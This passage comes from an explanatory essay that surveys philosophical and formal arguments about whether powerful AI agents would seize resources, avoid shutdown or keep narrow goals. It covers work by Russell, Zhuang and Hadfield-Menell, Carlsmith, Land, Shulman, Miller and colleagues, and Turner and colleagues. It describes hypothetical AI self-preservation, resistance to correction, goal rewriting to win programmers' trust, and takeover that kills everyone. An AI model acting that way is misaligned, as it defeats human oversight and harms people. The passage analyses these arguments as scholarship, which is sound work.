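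Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the same reasoning to Earth. Each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about a hundred million joules of chemical energy in living matter. An agent could find far more energy elsewhere, but that gives it no reason to leave Earth's alone. Anyone who expects it to spare Earth has to show that stripping the planet would use up more resources than it yields. The model predicts that the agent would trade with humans only while trade brought it more than force would.

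### What the model assumes

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems aren't mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. Their model adds a list of the assumptions that the conclusion depends on.

The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model always finds the best plan. A real machine would have to search with limited computing power and might never find a way to gain from using the biosphere. They reply that a powerful approximate maximiser would probably take the resources too if it could work out how.

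The model's regions affect each other only through the agent's pool of resources. The agent is outside the universe it acts on, so it has no body that anyone could damage and no off switch, unless someone adds one to the model. Other agents appear only as features of the regions, and the agent can already predict their behaviour, so a contest between equals is hard to represent.

Two further assumptions in the model favour expansion. Extra resources never do any harm, so the agent has no reason to refuse them. Only final states count, so the agent will use resources now to gain more later, even if that takes a billion years. An agent that wanted results soon would find far fewer of these investments worthwhile.

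The largest assumption is that the agent has this kind of utility function. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't claim that every powerful AI would have one. They conclude that designers could either avoid building maximisers or give them goals that include the right preferences about the region where people live.

### Variables left out of the objective

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a general reason to expect such results in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

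This happens because the variables trade off against each other. A self-driving car whose only objective is to reach the airport quickly will drive as fast as the engine allows, since caution adds to the journey time. Its objective doesn't include the passengers' safety, so the car will give up any amount of safety to save a second.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* explains why Russell's claim needs the word "often". The claim is likely to hold when maximising some variables pushes them to values we would never normally see, but it is less clearly true when the objective only requires plausible values. For example, a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees changes little else in the house.

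An example shows how much the omission could matter. There are 100 units of resources to share among four goods: understanding, friendship, beauty and well-being. People would give 25 units to each. An agent that counts only understanding gives it all 100. Another agent counts everything except beauty and divides the resources equally among the other three. How bad these results are depends on how the goods combine to make up human value:

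| How the goods combine | 25 units each | Beauty left out | Only understanding counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add up the units | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Add up the square roots | 20 | 17.3 | 10 |
| Take the fourth root of the product | 25 | 0 | 0 |

If the goods are perfect substitutes, as in the top row, nothing is lost, because an extra unit of understanding fully makes up for a missing unit of friendship. If value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts, each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. Four goods at 25 units each then give 4 × 5 = 20, while one good at 100 units gives 10. Half the value is lost, which is terrible but not total. If the amounts are multiplied together, a zero for any good makes the product zero, so leaving out beauty alone is as bad as leaving out everything but understanding.

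Yudkowsky's claim that one blow can destroy all value therefore requires something like the bottom row. Even there, if the agent that counts only understanding leaves 1 unit of each other good untouched, most of the value is lost but not all of it, since the fourth root of 97 × 1 × 1 × 1 is about 3.1.

Human goods probably don't all combine in the same way. People give up art for their families and don't think their lives have become worthless. But without consciousness, it is hard to see what friendship or beauty would be worth. Perhaps consciousness multiplies the value of the other goods, while many of those goods add to each other. Yudkowsky would then be wrong about most omissions, though right about some, such as consciousness.

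### When the loss has no limit

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved when an incomplete objective leads to disaster. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but physical limits prevent them all from increasing together. The human gives a robot a proxy, a stand-in objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps improving the world by that standard for ever.

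If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the room this creates to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, so the state wouldn't be final. Friendship, beauty and well-being fall to their minimum in this way in the example above. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state isn't necessarily bad, as the top row of the table shows.

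Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the human's utility falls below any given level, regardless of which attributes the proxy includes or how the robot pursues it. The first is that a world pushed far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. (Mathematically, for any given level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact.) Diminishing returns can satisfy this condition, because the robot then gives up more and more of the neglected attributes for gains that matter less and less. The second is that at least one neglected attribute can fall low enough.

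The square-root example shows why the second condition matters. Its goods can't go below zero, so human value stops falling at 10. If there could always be more misery, well-being could fall below zero without limit, and an agent that neglected it might produce a universe much worse than an empty one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its objective includes only the first two. Overall utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. The same happens whichever two of the four attributes the designers include. Early success with an incomplete objective is therefore poor evidence that the objective will keep working.

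The model is limited by its assumption that raising any attribute always leaves less room for the others. In real life, goods often support each other, as when friendship makes people healthier or a contented community brings in more revenue. An agent has some reason to look after a good its objective leaves out for as long as that good helps with the ones it counts. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a sufficiently capable agent will find a way to get the same help using fewer resources, as with the wheels and the hens.

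Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed two ways to avoid the disaster. If the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute steady, its gains also benefit the human. The human can also keep replacing the proxy with a better one, as long as the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than the human can respond. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. But the human has to remain able to correct the robot, which a maximiser that protects its utility function would try to prevent.

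### Whether human data would supply the missing values

An agent that values only one good out of four, or only paperclips, may seem a poor model of AI systems trained on vast amounts of human writing. That writing refers to love, beauty and fairness millions of times, so the systems' goals might come to include most of what people value.

On a page of the supplement about human training data, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such training helps, but not enough. They compare it to asking monkeys at typewriters for the first act of *Hamlet* instead of the complete works of Shakespeare, and correcting their typing errors, which improves their chances enormously but still leaves them hopeless. An AI has to learn facts about kindness to predict text about it, but it needn't want anyone to be kind.

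*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* argues that what an AI comes to want depends on what its training rewards, and that people who reward an AI for being helpful can't easily separate being helpful from getting people to call it helpful. Both produce the same ratings, and according to the paper, current systems are learning to get the ratings. *Human Values Are Contingent* suggests that human kindness began as something of an accident. It speculates that our ancestors used their own brains as templates for predicting other people, and that this is why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI that learned to predict people in some other way might not share that reaction.

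An AI could also mistake people's means for ends, like the hospital AI that kept its money and treated nobody. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in one simple constructed case, learning a goal from human choices that mix the two produces severe misalignment, even when the confusion is slight.

A more modest hope is that the AI would care about people a little and leave them a small part of the universe. A billionth of it would be more than humanity has ever had. Here it matters a great deal what the AI has learned. Suppose it has human values exactly right but gives them little weight. It wants the number of units it spends on paperclips, plus the square root of the number *h* that it spends on what people truly want:

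score = (100 − *h*) + √*h*

The score is highest when *h* is 0.25, meaning that a quarter of one percent goes to people, because the first small amount spent on them raises the score more than spending the same amount on paperclips. *On the fragility of values* similarly finds that a world run by an agent maximising human utility plus something else could be good. It concludes that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out in full, and that the fragile step is defining them.

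In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" would define those terms correctly. It might grant every wish, including someone's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Its other preferences would also interfere, so it might preserve people but alter them. They compare it to conservationists who love nature but, given the power, might remove the parasites that eat other animals alive.

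They don't think designers have to list every human value correctly. An AI could in principle aim at whatever people are trying to achieve, or would try to achieve if they were wiser, and this would be easier than completing moral philosophy. But they think current training methods can't reliably give an AI this aim.

These replies show that an AI can learn about human values without adopting them. They are less convincing as evidence of how bad a near miss would be. An AI with a slightly odd idea of helpfulness is much closer to what people want than a paperclip maximiser is, and the two would need a good deal of further optimisation to produce equally worthless results. The examples of misinterpreted wishes show that some near misses are terrible, but not that most are.

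### Whether other people would do any better

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the same reasoning to humans. If a future is worthless whenever the values that shape it are slightly wrong, it isn't obvious that other people's values would be close enough.

The closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith had found was "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise for it. Two sets of values may agree about ordinary choices, but a very powerful optimiser searches a vastly larger range of possibilities. At the extremes of that range, the two may differ so much that the best outcome by one standard is no better than a random outcome by the other. Carlsmith noted that the argument isn't conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the values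 stop agreeing.

The argument also applies to people. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both groups have human brains, think in similar ways and often write on the same blogs. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer that nothing existed. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with the blissful illusions that Yudkowsky considered worthless, which by his standard makes them much like paperclip maximisers.

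Carlsmith followed the reasoning to the absurd conclusion that the only safe dictator would be you at this exact moment. You couldn't trust even your future self with the universe, because your values might shift slightly if you read a book or fell in love. He said this was not Yudkowsky's view. He also thought a great many humans would produce something far better than paperclips, which suggests that small differences in values are not always fatal.

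One objection to the comparison is that humans would come to agree if they thought long and carefully enough. Carlsmith called this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody had yet defended. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's reflection on its tangled motives to lead somewhere unpredictable, and the same may be true of humans, whose motives are also tangled.

A better reply uses the example of the four goods. If somebody cares about the same four things as you but gives understanding twice the weight of each of the others, the multiplying formula makes their ideal division 40, 20, 20 and 20. By your standards this is worth the fourth root of 40 × 20 × 20 × 20, or about 23.8, which is about 5% less than the 25 from your own ideal division. The result is zero only if the other person leaves one of the goods out. So even if human values are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, most people could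 be safe for each other, while an AI that lacks one essential value is not safe for them.

This reply works only for people who differ in how they weigh the same goods. Carlsmith's friends place no value on contact with reality, and the negative utilitarian places none on happiness. Anyone who accepts the multiplying formula must also accept that such people would ruin the future if one of them controlled all of it.

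Carlsmith attributed much of the problem to this concentration of power, which no human has ever had. People with different values live together partly because they share some norms and partly because none of them can overrule everyone else. But he warned that dividing power among many AIs might not protect humans, since staple maximisers and thumbtack maximisers could share a lively economy in a universe where all the humans are dead. In his view, somebody with good values needs enough power to protect those values, though not enough to rule the universe.

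## The case that the drives are the only real ends

The British philosopher Nick Land, writing on his blog Xenosystems in the 2010s, thought that successful agents end up acting only for survival, resources and, above all, greater intelligence. Staple maximisers and thumbtack maximisers that share an economy would also compete in it, and on Land's view the successful ones would stop trying to make staples or thumbtacks. Anyone who expects them to fill the universe with these objects assumes, as Land did not, that each keeps its odd goal for ever, however intelligent it becomes and whatever its rivals do.

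### Land on means that grow into ends

Land stated his position in a post called "Against Orthogonality", which the blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. Land starts from a point his opponents accept. Even people who think an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal admit that some aims come with intelligence. He lists the four drives from Omohundro's 2007 talk. He then claims that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". His reason is that final values have only ever arisen in nature "through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". (Hypertrophy is overgrowth, as when a muscle swells with use.)

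Biology offers many examples of a means of survival or reproduction becoming something people want for its own sake. Our ancestors' taste for sugar helped them get enough energy, and people now enjoy diet drinks that provide almost none. Parental love kept children alive long enough to have children of their own, and people now love adopted children just as much. Land adds that anyone who looks outside nature for a higher purpose will not find one.

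Pollack finds the claim about nature plausible but calls the claim that there are no higher purposes a statement of faith, because Land can't know this. He thinks anyone who wants a purpose that is more than a personal choice has to believe in God. But he points out that if there is no higher purpose, people are free to choose their own goals, and Pollack himself might choose to love his neighbour.

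Even readers who agree with Land about nature can object to his reasoning. His sentence about hypertrophy concerns where final values come from. If parental love began as a means of spreading genes and then outgrew that role, it is now a final value, and nature has produced at least one purpose that isn't an Omohundro drive. A parent who runs into a burning house to save a child isn't trying to preserve himself or gain resources. Evolution explains why he feels as he does, but that doesn't mean he secretly wants something else. So Land's claim about the origin of values doesn't support, and nearly contradicts, his claim that the drives are the only real purposes.

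Land also argued that an advanced intelligence has to work on itself, so it would examine its goals as well as its methods and wouldn't stay loyal to a goal as stupid as making paperclips. Critics said that humanity is doomed if AIs follow only the drives. Land answered that this is no evidence that they won't, which seems fair, since a dreadful prediction can still be true.

### Gandhi's pill

A well-known thought experiment illustrates why agents protect their final goals. Somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can see that more would die if he took it.

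Land's version of the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent and might also change his values, in ways that Gandhi can't foresee without taking it. Land thought that refusing the pill means trusting something more than intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing. He considered that position self-contradictory, and unsustainable in practice because people who took the pill would defeat those who didn't.

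Critics replied that Gandhi could instead look for a way to become more intelligent that is less likely to alter his values, or first try to work out what it would mean for his values to change for the better.

The chess machine would treat Land's pill as a gamble. Suppose the pill doubles the number of games the machine could win, but carries a 40% chance that the machine will stop caring about chess and win none. The machine can then expect 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times as many wins as now, so it takes the pill. If the chance of losing interest is 60%, it can expect only 0.8 times as many, so it looks for a safer pill. In both cases it judges whether more intelligence is worth having by how many games it expects to win. Land's better argument is his prediction that agents willing to change would win out.

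### The cost of keeping a narrow goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, defends a version of that prediction. Its author accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, that an AI could understand human morality perfectly without caring about it, and that no argument is bound to convince every mind. The author also accepts that a crude optimiser that doesn't reflect on its goals could do enormous damage if it had automated laboratories, hacking skills and money. But the author disputes that we should expect an AI that reflects on itself and keeps improving to stay bound to some thin goal it picked up in training.

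The essay's main reason is that a goal such as making paperclips takes work to keep. A paperclip maximiser has to learn enough science and strategy to beat everyone else, while keeping a clear idea of what a paperclip is as its picture of the world changes. It has to keep caring about paperclips after it discovers that the goal was an accident. It also has to reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that pursue general capability directly.

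Changing concepts are a problem for some goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then works out that heaven doesn't exist. Paperclips do exist, but the laws of physics describe particles and fields, not paperclips. An AI that thinks in those terms needs a rule for which arrangements count as paperclips, and may have to revise the rule whenever its understanding of physics improves.

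The essay doesn't estimate how many resources this would take. The rule could be short, and an AI able to run a galaxy could presumably spare the resources to apply it. The amount might therefore be tiny, and would matter only if the competition were extremely close or extremely long.

A paperclip maximiser can also value intelligence as a means, studying physics and improving its own mind because both lead to more paperclips. An observer might be unable to tell it from an agent that values intelligence for its own sake. The essay's author accepts this but replies that selection also tests whether motives hold up under reflection and in situations the agent never anticipated.

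However, an agent that wants intelligence for its own sake also has a goal that holds back its growth. It would go on enlarging its mind even when factories or defences would help it grow more, whereas a paperclip maximiser would build the factories. Selection favours extra intelligence only while it gains an agent more resources than it uses. That may allow for a great deal of intelligence, but an agent that always wants more would eventually waste resources, as one that makes paperclips does.

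The essay describes intelligence as useful in every niche, whereas a claw is useful only in some. One reader objected that ants are enormously successful without much intelligence, and that vast numbers of simple programs, copying themselves using almost no resources, might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author answered that ants aren't competing with us to control the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

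The author also appeals to human history. Evolution gave people drives for status and exploration, and these somehow led to space rockets, category theory and "people ruining their lives over chess". This is good evidence that goals can change greatly as intelligence grows, but human goals have diverged instead of converging. Monks, mathematicians and chess addicts want very different things, and few of them want greater intelligence above all else.

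### Ten per cent growth against nine

The selection argument works best with numbers. Two agents start with 1 unit of resources each. One wants only to grow, so it reinvests all its gains and its resources increase by 10% in each period. The other is equally efficient but spends a tenth of its gains on paperclips, so it grows by 9%. After *t* periods, the ratio of their sizes is

(1.10 / 1.09)^*t*

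After 100 periods, the first agent is about 2.5 times larger than the second, and after 1,000 periods it is about 9,250 times larger. Almost everything then belongs to an agent that wants only to grow, although neither agent attacked the other and nobody planned the result.

But the paperclip maker has grown the whole time, and it makes more paperclips in each period than in the one before. It is in danger only if the two agents need the same resources and the larger one can take them.

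Growth at this rate also can't last long. One kilogram of machinery that grew by 10% a period would weigh more than a hundred billion suns after 1,000 periods. Since nothing travels faster than light, an expanding agent would run short of new matter, so small differences in growth would not have unlimited time to compound.

The result also depends on the second agent spending a constant share of its gains. Suppose it spends a constant amount instead, say 0.01 units in every period, which is a tenth of what it gains in the first. Its resources after *t* periods are

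0.1 + 0.9 × 1.10^*t*

It soon settles at about 90% of the other agent's size and never falls further behind. Looking after the people now on Earth might have a similarly limited effect, because their needs don't grow each time the agent reaches another star.

### Shulman's patient colonists

The researcher Carl Shulman gave a more general reply in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). He imagined two civilisations that start colonising an otherwise uninhabited part of the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. It seems the Locusts should win, because they put no resources into happiness.

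Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians can at first expand like Locusts. They would send probes that build copies of themselves at each star, and the copies would travel on to other stars. The Eudaimonians would turn their resources to making people happy only after the probes had reached the most distant galaxies they could.

The main drawback of this plan is that each probe has to carry an instruction about what to do at the end. Shulman suggested that this might add only a billionth to the data a probe stores, since it already needs an AI, star maps and a huge library of technology. Because most of the probe's mass is fuel and machinery, the extra data might slow it by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Meteorites and uneven distances between stars would make far more difference.

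Postponing also serves the spender's own goal better. If growth in the example stops after 100 periods, an agent that has reinvested everything has 13,781 units to turn into paperclips. The one that spent a tenth of its gains has 5,529 units left and has already used about 614, for a total of 6,143. A patient paperclip maximiser would therefore reinvest everything even without rivals.

The gap doesn't close completely, because the stored instruction still costs something. The table shows how far ahead the agent that wants only growth would be if the instruction reduced the other agent's gains by a billionth:

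| What the other agent spends on its goal | Lead after 100 periods | Lead after 1,000 periods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth of its gains | 2.5 times as large | 9,250 times as large |
| 0.01 units a period | 1.11 times as large | 1.11 times as large |
| A billionth of its gains until growth ends | Less than one part in 100 million | Less than one part in 10 million |

Shulman's argument requires the race to end. If resources continued for a trillion trillion light years, probes that were even a trillionth slower would lose, because faster ones would eventually surround them. But because the universe is expanding, probes can reach only the galaxies within a few billion light years. The argument also requires the instruction to survive billions of rounds of copying. Shulman thought this was realistic because computers can compare several copies and correct errors, which makes lasting mutations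 much rarer than in living things.

The economist Robin Hanson agreed in a comment that patient colonists could keep a large share of the resources not burned in the race, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

Another reader raised a more serious worry, that colonists might have to use all their resources to defend what they owned. Shulman replied that the distances between stars are very large, and that colonists who couldn't hold a star system for trillions of years could at least use its resources quickly. His reply seems right if defence takes fairly few resources. If attackers always have the advantage, it may never be safe to stop competing, in which case an agent that waits until it is safe will never make any paperclips.

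### When only one agent is left

Selection requires agents that differ, so that some can displace others. A singleton has no rivals, so nothing overtakes it if it grows by 9% instead of 10%. A thin goal therefore has to survive competition only until the agent that holds it wins, provided that agent can then stop new rivals from appearing.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this the strongest objection and replies that a singleton still has to repair itself, control its own descendants and prepare for threats it can't fully predict, all of which takes intelligence. In the discussion of the essay, the author compared such an agent to Rome and the British Empire, which dominated their worlds for a time but later stagnated and broke up.

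These tasks give a singleton a reason to stay intelligent, but intelligence could remain a means of protecting the paperclips. The empires are also a weak comparison, because they had rivals and each generation of rulers had its own ideas about what the empire was for. A singleton made of software could keep exact copies of its goal and check them against each other. The bigger danger is that colonies light years apart would drift from the original goal and start to compete, which would restart selection. Preventing that would take very reliable copying, as in Shulman's argument.

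The author also finds it contradictory that an AI could be reflective enough to conquer everyone yet never notice that its goal was an accident of training. But the AI could notice this and keep pursuing the goal. Most people who learn that parental love evolved because it helped spread genes still love their children.

The essay lists findings that would count against its argument:

- More capable AI models keep the exact targets of their training even when their concepts change greatly.
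- Self-modifying systems protect the goals they started with and don't drift towards keeping more options open.
- Agents that pursue intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow targets in complex environments.
- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in humans or AIs.
- A singleton fixes a thin goal in place before selection can act on it.

The last finding would come too late to be useful. The contest between agents seems the easiest to study, because researchers could run it in simulated worlds. A fair test would have to include narrow agents that pursue intelligence as a means, since Omohundro and Bostrom describe agents of that kind.

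### Goals that change without converging

Jessica Taylor, whose work the 2026 essay draws on, accepts that intelligence changes an agent's goals but doesn't think it leads all agents to the same ones. In 2024, she called this view the obliqueness thesis and contrasted it with two claims that are more extreme.

The first is Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that giving an intelligent agent a strange goal adds no difficulty to building it beyond what comes from the goal itself. At the opposite extreme is what Taylor called the diagonality thesis, that final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She wrote her own definition because she hadn't found an exact one in Land's work.

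Taylor rejects strong orthogonality partly because some preferences are hard to combine with high intelligence. For example, a much more intelligent agent with circular preferences would probably notice and change them. Goals also depend on concepts, and more intelligent agents tend to replace their concepts with more accurate ones. Taylor doesn't know of any satisfactory way to translate an old goal into new concepts without changing it.

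But Taylor also rejects the diagonality thesis, because the theory of rational choice doesn't determine an agent's utility function or its beliefs about questions that no evidence could settle. Two perfectly rational agents could therefore want different universes. Taylor guessed that values are only about 3 degrees away from Land's diagonal but admitted that it is unclear what this number measures.

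Defenders of the strong form reply that their claim is about what designers who understand intelligence deeply could build from scratch. They agree that training and competition make some goals much more likely than others. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which question to ask. Evidence about which goals training and competition favour can't show that a carefully designed paperclip maximiser is hard to build.

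If Taylor is right, an AI's first goal still matters a great deal, because two AIs that start with different goals will both change but needn't end up with the same goal. One might develop a richer idea of human well-being and the other a very peculiar idea of paperclips.

### Agents that rewrite their goals to bargain

Miller and colleagues describe an AI that changes its final goal for the sake of the goal it already has. Their paperclip maximiser reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they wouldn't believe it, because it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and makes its code easier to read so that they can check the change.

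An AI that cares only about paperclips can sometimes expect to devote more resources to them by changing its goal. Suppose it has a 10% chance of surviving with its old goal, and would then use 100 units of resources for paperclips. The expected amount is 10 units. If changing the goal raises the chance of survival to 90% and half the resources then go to the programmers, the expected amount for paperclips is 0.9 × 50, or 45 units.

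An agent can also get more than its share by changing its goal. Suppose two agents have to divide $100, and both get nothing if they disagree. If one has visibly given itself a terrible penalty for accepting less than $80, the other does best to take $20. If both have done this, neither gets anything. These tricks work only if others can see at least part of the agent's utility function. A more intelligent agent will probably be better at choosing them, so Miller and colleagues conclude that the agent's final goal would depend partly on its intelligence.

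How far the goal changes depends on the agent's surroundings. An agent much more powerful than everyone else doesn't need to please anybody, so it keeps its goal. An agent with a few powerful neighbours changes its goal somewhat. The goal changes most when many agents compete for the resources they need to survive, all have the same technology, and any that fall slightly behind die. If they can't agree to limit the competition, each has to keep giving up a little more of its original goal to become a better ally or a harder target. Eventually nearly all the weight in their utility functions goes to influencing other agents, just as competition between firms can remove nearly all their profit.

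This argument comes closer than the others to deriving Land's conclusion, and it is similarly bleak. Bostrom has described a related contest whose winners might not even be conscious. But the agents come to pursue whatever helps them survive among other agents, which may not be intelligence, and they may not all end up with the same goal. If aggressive agents do well against passive ones but ruin each other in fights, the stable result is a mixture of both.

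The original goal also probably never disappears completely. Miller and colleagues show why an agent would want to protect it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser allies with a thumbtack maximiser, and both change their goals to value the two products equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Peace would bring so many thumbtacks that, by their new standard, it is worth losing every paperclip. They agree, and the former paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips even though it consented to every step.

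A more careful agent would have refused any later change that made things worse by its original standard. Such a safeguard makes allies trust the agent less, which limits how much it can protect. Even so, a small remaining preference for paperclips could matter a lot if the competition ended. An agent that was already safe would gain little from devoting more resources to survival, and could use most of them for whatever else it still cared about.

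### Survival as the only goal

Jamie Freestone, a writer on evolution and AI, treats survival the way Land treats intelligence. Alignment researchers worry that an AI whose goal is to manage someone's schedule would protect itself so that it could keep managing it. Freestone agrees that an AI might protect itself but thinks this explanation is backwards. Anything that fails to keep itself going tends to disappear, so he regards self-perpetuation as the final goal and managing the schedule as the instrumental one.

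Freestone's main example is a glowing bacterium that lives inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The squid feeds it sugar, and its light hides the squid's silhouette from predators below. Each bacterium releases a little of a signalling chemical and lights up only when the chemical's concentration is high, which normally means that it is inside a squid with many others. The bacteria understand none of this, but Freestone argues that they glow because glowing helps them persist, and that anything an AI does for long must likewise exist because it helps the AI persist.

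*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* similarly argues that the one supreme goal of any agent is to exist in a competitive world. On this view, people's sense of having other purposes is an illusion that evolution created.

Both arguments treat a condition for reaching goals as the goal itself. An agent has to exist for a while to do anything, but that doesn't mean it does everything in order to exist. The coffee robot, for example, dodges trucks so that it can get the coffee. Natural selection doesn't always favour an individual's survival either. Many salmon die soon after they spawn, because their ancestors left more descendants by putting all their energy into a single breeding season.

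Freestone's view also conflicts with Land's, although both say that the drives come first. Survival doesn't require intelligence, since bacteria have lasted for billions of years without becoming intelligent. An AI that kept rewriting itself to become more intelligent might eventually have nothing in common with the AI that started the process. Land's standard would count this as a success, but it is doubtful that the original AI would have preserved itself.

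Freestone qualifies his claim heavily. He thinks all goals are partly illusory, and even survival isn't a goal in the full sense, because evolution doesn't aim at anything. He also thinks people are safe from rogue AI as long as the tasks they give an AI have no connection with its survival and reproduction.

But he allows for exceptions. Predators sometimes eat so much of their prey that they starve, and a parasite can be so deadly that it dies out along with its host. Similarly, he says, an AI could gain immense power, kill everyone while making paperclips, and then shut down because nobody was left to run the power stations. Such an AI would have survived long enough to achieve a goal other than its own survival.

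## Whether such an agent would try to take everything

The AI Freestone imagines, which kills everyone while making paperclips, has to take a great many resources first. Even if resources are useful for almost any goal, an agent won't necessarily try to take all of them, because that also depends on what it would give up to get them and whether it ever has enough. A maximiser leaves the universe empty of what people value only if it does try to take them all, and that claim needs a separate argument.

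In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates the two claims in Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. The first is that some things would help with many different goals, and the second is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The argument for catastrophe needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the stronger claim that agents are likely to pursue these things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

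In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) also argues that gaining resources can take more time and effort than it is worth. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, since he values his time more than the money and would probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

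Some people reply that a superintelligence could get resources at very little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis leaves open. That seems only half right, because costs also depend on ability. An agent that can build a factory in an hour has more time left for whatever else it wants to do.

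### Counting end states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known mathematical argument that agents seek power. It uses a standard model from reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding them. In this model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and each state gives it some reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. Turner and colleagues asked which actions are optimal for most ways of assigning rewards to states.

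Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to state A, and the right path leads through a hallway to a choice of B, C or D. Once the agent enters one of these four states, it stays there forever. The agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future, so the hallway makes no difference. Going right is best unless A has the highest reward of the four. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so going right is best with probability 3/4.

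If A is the state of being switched off, three quarters of these random goals give the agent a reason to avoid it, even though none of them includes survival. With 999 end states on the right, the share would be 99.9%.

The result doesn't depend on independent draws. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, and only 6 of these give A the 10. Going right is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues' theorem generalises this count. It applies when one set of end states contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping some states would fit the smaller set inside the larger. Under certain conditions on the layout, at least as many rearrangements of any rewards then favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

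They illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on a single final screen, but staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes possible. Avoiding the ghosts is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards at the fork are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 at A, where it can only get A's reward. In the hallway its power is 3/4, because it can choose the highest of three rewards, which is 3/4 on average.

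The theorem concerns optimal policies in small worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues say that even superhuman policies produced by training are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They also acknowledge that some ways of assigning rewards may be more likely in practice than others. If training reliably produces an agent for which A is best, that agent will go left, no matter how many other goals would make going right the better choice.

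The theorem is also about avoiding an end state, which requires much less than taking everything. An agent that goes right and settles in C avoids shutdown without taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

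### What random desires would predict

Gallow also starts from random goals but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns a score to each way the world could go, based on how much she wants it. The scores are drawn independently and have the same average, and each is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it.

Under these assumptions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. For any set of scores that makes her prefer seizing a power station to dancing the Macarena, there is an equally likely set that makes her prefer to dance. In the second set, each score is the same distance from the average but on the opposite side.

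When there are more than two acts, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others. In an online draft of the paper, Gallow describes three biases, one of which is towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act that could lead to many different worlds is an average of many scores, and averages are rarely extreme. An act with one certain result is more often the best available, and also more often the worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses the three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

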